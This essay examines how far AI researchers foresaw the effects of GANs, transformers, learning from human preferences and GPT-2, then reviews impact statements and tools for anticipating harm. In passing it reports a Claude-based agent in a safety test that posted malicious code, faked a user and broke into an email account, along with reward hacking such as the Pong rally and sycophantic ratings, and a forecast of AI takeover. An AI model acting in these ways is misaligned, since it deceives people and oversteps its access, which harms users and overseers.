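A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. For any kind of image, the ideal estimate is p/(p + g), where p is how common that kind is in the real data and g is how common it is in the generator's output. If smiling faces are four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the ideal estimate for a smiling face is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Training pushes the generator towards images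 with high estimates, so it produces more smiling faces. In theory, this continues until every kind of image is equally common in both sets and the discriminator's estimate is always 50%.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Its experiments used handwritten digits, faces and small pictures of objects. Its suggestions for future work were all technical, such as faster training and control over what the generator produces. The paper mentioned no products or harms.

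AI-generated faces went from crude to nearly indistinguishable from photographs between 2014 and 2017, as shown by examples from papers reproduced in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Two years later the company Deeptrace counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

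The first face-swapping programs used a design older than GANs, which compresses one person's face and rebuilds it as another's. GANs later made face-swapped videos more convincing, and people used them to make portraits of non-existent people for fake social media accounts. GANs also helped lead to programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls them an "initial enabler" of that field, though most such programs now use other methods.

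Faked photographs were probably foreseeable in 2014. "Generative Adversarial Nets", published that year, described training a network to produce output that a detector can't tell from the real thing, and one of the test sets consisted of faces. The main victims were foreseeable too, at least to someone who knew that people had been sharing doctored nude pictures of celebrities online since the 1990s, but an expert in neural networks had no particular reason to think of that. It would have been much harder to predict when the fakes would become convincing, because the 2014 images were too poor to fool anyone.

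### The transformer

The transformer is a neural network design for sequences such as sentences. Most earlier designs processed one word at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. A transformer instead computes three lists of numbers for every word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to score how relevant each word is to the first, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "the dog slept because it was tired", most of the weight for "it" might go to "dog". During training the network can do this for all the words at once, which makes good use of chips that run many calculations in parallel.

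In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used the Transformer mainly to translate English into German and French. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it scored 28.4 for German on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, more than two points above the best earlier system. It also did well at analysing the grammar of English sentences.

They made a few predictions, mostly as plans:

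- They intended to extend the transformer to images, audio and video. Other researchers had done all three within a few years.
- They wanted to make its writing less sequential. ChatGPT still produced one piece of a word at a time, and later models improved partly by writing out long chains of reasoning first.
- They thought the weights might make models easier to interpret. The weights turned out to be an unreliable guide to why a model gives a particular answer.

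The paper contains nothing about chatbots, computer programming, homework or any harm. Getting from translation to ChatGPT required other ideas, as Rosenberg's argument about complementary inventions would suggest. One was to train a model on huge amounts of ordinary text before giving it any particular task, which OpenAI did with a transformer in 2018. Another was to use far more computation in training. The largest model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and GPT-3, three years later, took about 3 × 10²³, about 14,000 times as many.

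### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, which programmers struggle to write for many tasks, such as cleaning a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network learns to score the clips so that the scores predict those choices. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. The system then practises to raise its predicted score, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

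The team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward formula. In some tests, a program replaced the person and chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. The results could be strange when all of the program's comparisons came from the start of training. In the video game Pong, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

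In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano and colleagues cited concerns that AI systems would pursue goals that conflict with what people want, and hoped that powerful systems would eventually serve "complex human values". They did not mention chatbots. OpenAI later applied their method to language models, and in 2022 used it to help turn GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it was given, into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

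In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered people excessively, and partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As in the earlier Pong result, the system had learned to maximise a score that captured only part of the real goal. The researchers had foreseen this type of failure, though not flattery in particular.

In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano judged that the work had done more good than harm. He thought companies would have found other ways to make their models helpful, and that safety researchers needed a working version before they could study its flaws. He was assessing his own work, and nobody can check what the companies would have done without it.

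By 2026 he was far more worried about AI in general. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. In November, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with nobody able to stop them, and that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the first year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI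 takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

If the 10% risk for the first year and the 50% risk over three years are based on the same pace of development, most of the risk comes in the last two years, which account for 40 of the 50 percentage points. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two would be 0.4/0.9, or 44%. It is too early to score this forecast, and even in 2029 a single outcome will not show whether 50% was right, especially if governments slow AI development in response to warnings like this one.

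According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton and Christiano also described training on human preferences as a temporary fix. The method rewards a system for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Their description is consistent with the 2017 paper, which presented the method as a step towards practical use rather than a solution.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

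*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* set out to foresee how people might use AI to harm the security of others. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a security company and OpenAI. They considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years, and they left out job losses, accidents and races between companies.

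Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of AI systems. Once trained, a system can do a task cheaply, and people can run many copies of it. Others can often reproduce a new algorithm within weeks. An attacker who uses AI can stay anonymous and keep a psychological distance from the victim. The researchers inferred that AI would make existing attacks more common, create new ones, and make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

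Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Suppose a tailored message costs $20 in labour and tricks 5% of recipients, and each victim loses $300. The criminal takes in an average of $15 per message, $5 less than it cost. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the average profit is $14.90 per message, and ordinary people become worth attacking. This argument doesn't depend on knowing which AI system will write the messages.

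| Misuse named in 2018 | What had happened by 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI writes personalised phishing messages | Criminals do this routinely |
| Criminals imitate a real person's voice, or appear as that person on a video call | A fraud with a cloned voice made news in 2019. In 2024 a company lost about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues |
| AI does much of the work of hacking | In 2025 Anthropic reported a state-backed spying campaign in which its model did most of the work |
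| Fake videos show leaders making inflammatory statements | A crude video of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender appeared in March 2022 |
| Doctored road signs crash driverless cars | Researchers have fooled such systems in tests, but there is no well-known attack |
| Terrorists use robots that find and kill a chosen person | No well-documented case |

The digital and political forecasts did well, although some of the events came after the five-year period ended in February 2023. The physical forecasts did much worse. In the audits, too, forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts about machines that move around in the world.

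These correct predictions were partly extensions of what already existed. Researchers had already built a program that wrote tailored phishing messages on Twitter, and companies were selling voice imitation. The rule that criminals will eventually use whatever works in a demonstration would have predicted most of the correct items, but it would also have predicted the attacks on driverless cars. The report was most useful for its reasoning about cost, which explains why phishing would spread before killer robots.

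The timing of misuse was harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a 2017 security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. No case had been publicly documented when they wrote, and the cloned-voice fraud came to light only in 2019. Criminals may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing, so it is difficult to judge whether the forecast was right.

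*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) doesn't include fake sexual images in its list of scenarios. The list covers digital, physical and political security, and sexual abuse doesn't fit easily into any of these. The authors warned that people would "undoubtedly" invent misuses they had not foreseen, but Reddit users had begun posting fake sexual images a few months before the report came out. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised pictures of real women and children on request.

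The report also excluded AI systems that do harm without anyone asking them to. In his lectures, Christiano described a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. Field reports that when a human obstructed the agent, it created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable, and broke into the software maintainer's email account. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to impersonate people, but in their scenarios a malicious person always directed it.

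### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the decision, names three misuses that worried the company: fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months while it and outside partners looked for harm. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped the delay would give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

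By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse", and it released the full model. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the delay may have prevented the harm. But in August two graduate students had released their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of computing time, and no wave of misuse followed. GPT-2 was therefore probably not very dangerous even when publicly available, although some misuse may have gone undetected.

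*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that people still argued over the decision, but that others continued to recommend staged release. It also describes a less successful attempt in 2022, when Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later.

OpenAI correctly predicted that people would misuse generated text but misjudged which misuses would be most common. In March 2022 it published what it had learned from policing GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. It had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be so common. Its early assessments had concentrated on political influence campaigns and paid less attention to spam for dubious medical products and to racist role-play, both of which it then encountered.

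The three original fears later came true. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported shutting down more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including networks of scammers, hackers and covert propagandists. It said most were using AI to speed up old methods, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted for existing attacks. The 2019 forecast was right about the uses and the mechanism but several years too early, and GPT-2 itself played little part in the misuse.

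Some of the largest effects came from people who meant no harm. Students used ChatGPT to write their homework, and many people turned to it when they were in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them might have been just as distressed without a chatbot, but a company that looks mainly for malicious users will not prepare for users in distress.

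OpenAI predicted benefits more accurately. In 2019 it said that language models could help people write prose, poetry and computer programs. GPT-2 wrote code poorly, but by 2021 programmers were using one of its successors at work.

### Language models that design proteins

None of these papers mentioned designing proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 language models can design proteins using reasoning and computer code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Binding to a target is an early step towards a drug, and most findings that look promising never become treatments.

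Part of this was foreseeable in 2017. A protein is a chain of building blocks of 20 main types, so biologists write it as a string of letters. The transformer was a general method for learning patterns in strings, and researchers were training transformers on protein sequences by 2019. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a later model of this kind, trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function.

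It was much less obvious that a general-purpose model would also be able to do it. That depended on later advances in reasoning and programming, and in 2017 nobody had good grounds to expect those advances from a translation system. Someone deciding whether to fund the transformer could reasonably have predicted that it would be useful for other kinds of sequence, but could not have estimated its value to medicine.

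### Whether silence means that authors foresaw nothing

The technical papers leave most parts of a forecast blank:

| Source | Use | Mechanism | Date | Scale | Social effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, Wiener and Good | Right in broad terms | Good guessed neural networks | Too early where given | Vague | Loss of control, not yet settled |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Realistic images, but no application | Right | None given | None given | None given |
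| Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Right about other media, missed chatbots | Right | None given | None given | None given |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Right about teaching complex goals, missed chatbots | Right | None given | None given | Hoped AI would serve human values, not yet settled |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right about fraud and hacking, mostly wrong so far about robots | Mostly right | Often too early | Vague | Partly right |
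| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right, but missed common misuses | Right | Too early | Too high at first | Partly right |

Authors may have expected social effects that they didn't write about in their papers. In 2014 and 2017, researchers seldom discussed such effects in technical papers, and the leading AI conference didn't require them to until 2020. The absence of a prediction is stronger evidence that authors hadn't thought of a harm if those who think of one usually mention it. Suppose half of all authors had thought of a harm. If only 5% of them would mention it, there is still a 49% chance (0.475/0.975) that the authors had thought of one when their paper mentions none. If 80% would mention it, the chance falls to 17% (0.1/0.6).

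There is some direct evidence that authors kept such thoughts out of their papers. Dario Amodei is an author of both the 2017 paper on human preferences, which doesn't discuss malicious use, and the 2018 report on malicious use, which appeared eight months later. He may have become interested in the subject in between, but the Oxford workshop took place before the 2017 paper came out. Ian Goodfellow was also warning in public by the end of 2017 that people would no longer be able to rely on video as evidence, though this doesn't show what he expected when his paper came out in 2014.

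Other evidence suggests that many researchers really weren't worried. At the 2026 lectures Hinton said that for most of his career he and his peers had assumed it would be a good thing if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Later events may have affected his memory. But Turing, Wiener and Good had published warnings to the contrary decades earlier, so if he is right, these researchers could easily have found the warnings and did not take them seriously. Letters, grant applications and drafts from the time would be better evidence, but for most AI research nobody has yet collected them.

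## Interviews, impact statements and trials of methods for anticipating harm

Papers leave out much of what their authors were thinking, so some researchers have asked authors directly. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Half were professors, and the rest were PhD students or postdocs. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 said their own research had already had unintended consequences. Yet none routinely tried to anticipate them, and four said they spent no time on it.

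Most of the researchers found out about problems when other people began using their work. One had released a demonstration that few people were expected to try. The public tested it with more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it.

The interviewees described two main barriers to anticipating consequences. They had no method for doing it, and none had used the card decks and toolkits that designers have developed to help. They were also under pressure to publish quickly. Do and colleagues compare these barriers to two of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences, ignorance and immediate interest.

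Some interviewees relied on their university's ethics board, although under US rules these boards should protect the participants in a study and should not review its effects on society. Others assumed that research meant to help people was unlikely to hurt them.

All 20 interviewees did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems used by the public. Many still thought their research was too far from the public to do much harm. Theorists have even fewer users who might complain, so they probably think about consequences less, but these interviews aren't evidence of that.

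### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, "both positive and negative". There was no control group, but the rule produced a dated record of what researchers were willing to say they expected. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed all 1,898 statements by computer for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a random sample of 300 for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

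The average statement was 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation (the study of finding the best solution to a problem), but only 2% in applications. Theory and optimisation together made up 17% of the papers and about 43% of the opt-outs. The instructions allowed very theoretical work to skip the statement, but three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement.

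Nanayakkara and colleagues found that theorists disagreed about the consequences of their work. In 27 of the 300 impact statements, researchers indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, they described their work as theoretical but named possible or indirect consequences, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information. Of all 300 statements, 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, while only 6% discussed jobs and 6% the media, including fake images and news.

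In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined 35 impact statements. They criticized theorists who claimed to be exempt, arguing that general methods are not neutral. For example, developers built programs to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and people later used such programs to predict suicidal intent. Even without foreseeing that use, the developers could have warned that their programs might be unreliable on other kinds of text.

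A theorist who writes that a paper has no foreseeable consequences may well be right, even if the paper turns out to have a large effect in 40 years that nobody could have inferred from it in 2020. One paper's statement that the work "does not have any negative societal impacts" is much harder to justify.

In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most had spent less than two hours on their impact statements, and almost half had spent less than one. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the misuse that followed still surprised OpenAI.

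Authors had little incentive to write better impact statements, because reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its statement. A separate ethics review could lead to rejection, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that only 13 of more than 9,400 submissions reached the ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

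### Why a checklist replaced the statements

The next year's organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The checklist also covers topics such as whether others can reproduce the results. The organisers built it into the paper template, hoping authors would think about the questions while writing rather than at the last minute.

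One drawback of the change was that any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, whereas impact statements had not. The organisers added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for more technical results. Authors could also answer "no" to the question about harm without having their paper rejected for it. That was still generally true in the version reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), although by then the organisers rejected papers without review if they had no checklist.

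Checklists do not ensure much reflection either. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, 45% wrote nothing or at most ten words.

Word counts are a crude test, since a short answer such as "we only prove a theorem" may be a good one. A "no" means only that the paper does not discuss risks, though Jinnath and Zhao sometimes treat it as a claim that the work has no risks. A "yes" can also be misleading, because some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

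### Whether to ask this of foundational research

The US National Science Foundation has asked a related question since 1997, when it began judging research proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. Applicants can satisfy the second by teaching or by bringing more people into science, so a mathematician doesn't have to predict a use for a theorem.

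The rule gives grant applicants no reason to discuss harm. One researcher told Do and colleagues that applicants usually keep their impact sections positive because they want the money. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some NeurIPS authors wrote mostly about benefits because they confused the conference's requirement with the kind used in grant applications.

One argument for asking researchers about harm is that they can change direction most easily at the start of a project, and they know better than anyone what their method can do. Answering also takes little time. If each of the 9,400 submissions to NeurIPS in 2020 took an hour of extra work, the total was about five years of one person's working time, which is tiny compared with the time spent on the research itself. Even bad forecasts would be useful to historians, who have very little evidence of what the inventors of earlier methods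 expected.

The case against impact statements starts from one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that people know least about a technology's effects when it is new. A general method may have hundreds of uses, and an expert in optimisation has no special insight into criminals or hospital patients. Authors also worry that admitting possible harms will make reviewers less likely to accept their paper. If authors respond with stock phrases, readers may wrongly assume that someone has checked for danger.

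Asking authors only what their method makes easier or cheaper would avoid some of these problems, and people who study social effects could assess those. The inventors of GANs, for example, could have written that better versions would make realistic pictures of faces easy to produce, and left the rest to an expert on harassment. Authors may have nothing to write about a theorem with no known use, and requiring a statement anyway will mostly produce filler.

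### How the tools work

Researchers have built several tools to supply the method that the interviewees lacked. The simplest is a list of structured questions. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) designed a form with the help of 25 researchers at technology companies and 16 other people, most of them experienced in assessing impacts. It asks a researcher to:

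1. Describe the project and the applications it might have.
2. List everyone it might affect, from individual users to governments.
3. Describe the best outcome for each of them.
4. List the harms that could come from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse, and use exactly as intended.
5. Judge how likely, how large, how concentrated and how distant in time each harm is.
6. Plan how to reduce the most serious ones, or how to persuade someone else to.

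Scenario writing makes the possibilities more concrete. In one exercise, designers start from a news headline and write a fictional story about how a technology led to it. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does something similar on a large scale. Given a plan to use AI for hiring, a language model lists the people involved, such as applicants, managers and applicants' families. The system pairs each of them with ways the AI might fail, such as rejecting a qualified applicant, and for each pair writes the start of a story that asks the reader to imagine being that person. Paid online participants and a language model then complete the story by describing a harm.

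Other tools draw on harms that have already happened. One is BLIP (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024), which two of the researchers behind the 20 interviews helped to build. It searches technology magazines for articles about a technology's bad effects, and uses a language model to summarise them and sort them by the part of life affected. In a check of 50 summaries, 42 were accurate, but the sorting was right only 38% of the time.

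*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works inside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. If someone starts building a therapy chatbot, the tool shows news reports of similar projects that went wrong. A language model then suggests possible uses, people who could be affected and possible harms, all of which the user can edit. Such alerts may be necessary, because the design process included six people without expertise in responsible AI, and none of them had usually thought about harm at this stage.

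### What the trials found

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues, question form | 15 research interns at one company | None | 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider harms |
| Buçinca and colleagues, AHA! | 98 online workers | Workers alone, GPT-3 alone, or both | Both together produced more varied harms than either alone |
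| Pang and colleagues, BLIP | 9 computer scientists | Memory, then web search, then BLIP | 6.1 harms from memory, 3.9 more from searching, 7.0 more with BLIP |
| Wang and colleagues, Farsight | 42 people building AI applications | Existing resources | Users became better at identifying harms unaided, and found it more useful |

The form worked least well for theory. An intern in reinforcement learning theory found most of the questions about impact inapplicable, spent 25 minutes on the form and wrote 147 words, compared with an average of about 800. But an intern in mathematics spent an hour and wrote 702 words, so researchers doing abstract work can still have something to say. All 15 interns would recommend the form to others, but 8 did not agree that they would use it again.

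The BLIP result is hard to interpret. Participants used BLIP last, after they had already listed the obvious harms, which put it at a disadvantage. But they also spent longer on it and could copy harms straight from its summaries. Per minute, they added about 0.8 harms from memory, 0.5 from searching the web and 0.7 with BLIP, so BLIP was somewhat more efficient than a web search. In a second study, six researchers used BLIP on their own projects, and all found several relevant harms, in less than 15 minutes on average.

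AHA! produced 4,113 harms for five planned uses of AI, an average of more than 800 each. Reading the list for one use would take almost 14 hours at one harm a minute. Some of the nine professionals who reviewed its output pointed out that the tool replaces the work of thinking of harms with that of reviewing them. AHA! also needs a description of how someone will use the AI, which researchers developing a general method usually can't give.

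Newer tools are meant to make suggestions more specific and persuasive. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that suggests one risk at a time in under ten words. The model is instructed to avoid phrases like "Creates bias in the system" and to say how the harm would happen, such as by ranking job applicants with non-English names lower. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses memorable stories to reach developers who think responsible-AI work doesn't apply to them.

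*RiskLens* (2026) concludes from BLIP, Farsight and similar tools that it is valuable to combine real examples of harm with time to reflect on one's own project. The trials support this if the aim is a longer and more varied list of possible harms, but they did not test whether the lists were good forecasts.

### Checking whether the harms occur

Most trials count the harms people list or ask someone to rate them. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, for example, scores harms suggested by language models on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A plausible harm can still fail to happen, like the well-known attack on driverless cars that Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018.

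Suppose a project eventually causes ten kinds of harm. One researcher lists five harms beforehand, and three of them occur. Another lists 50, and four occur. A trial that scores researchers by the number of harms they list would rate the second ten times as high, although 46 of that researcher's predictions were wrong and only one more was right than in the first list.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. It applies the same labels to the AI risks that companies disclose and to 1,901 real incidents, so the two can be compared. However, it also counts disclosures of harms that AI has already caused. A test of foresight would have to use only disclosures made before the first incident of the same type.

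The NeurIPS statements from 2020 would be good material for such a test, because they are public and dated and cover ordinary papers as well as famous ones. A study could work like this:

1. Draw papers at random from each subject area, and include those that opted out.
2. Have one team list every use and harm that each statement names.
3. Have a second team, which has not read the statements, trace each paper's later effects through citations, patents, product documents and incident reports.
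4. Label both lists in the same way, and count the harms that authors predicted, missed and wrongly expected.
5. Repeat the scoring after swapping each statement with one from another paper in the same area.

Swapping a paper's impact statement for a random neighbour's provides a baseline. If the neighbour's statement predicts the paper's effects just as well, the authors knew about their field but had no particular insight into their own work. Keeping the teams apart would limit hindsight bias.

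Organisers could test the tools by randomly assigning new authors a blank page, a question form or a language model's suggestions, and asking them to estimate the probability of each harm. Comparing the groups' Brier scores after five and ten years would show whether any of the tools had improved the forecasts.

The main difficulty is that few papers have effects anyone can trace. If 2% of the 2020 papers had contributed to a documented harm by now, that would be about 38 papers, including only about four of the 195 theory papers. Researchers could learn something about applied work from a sample of that size, but for theory they would need many more papers or several more decades.
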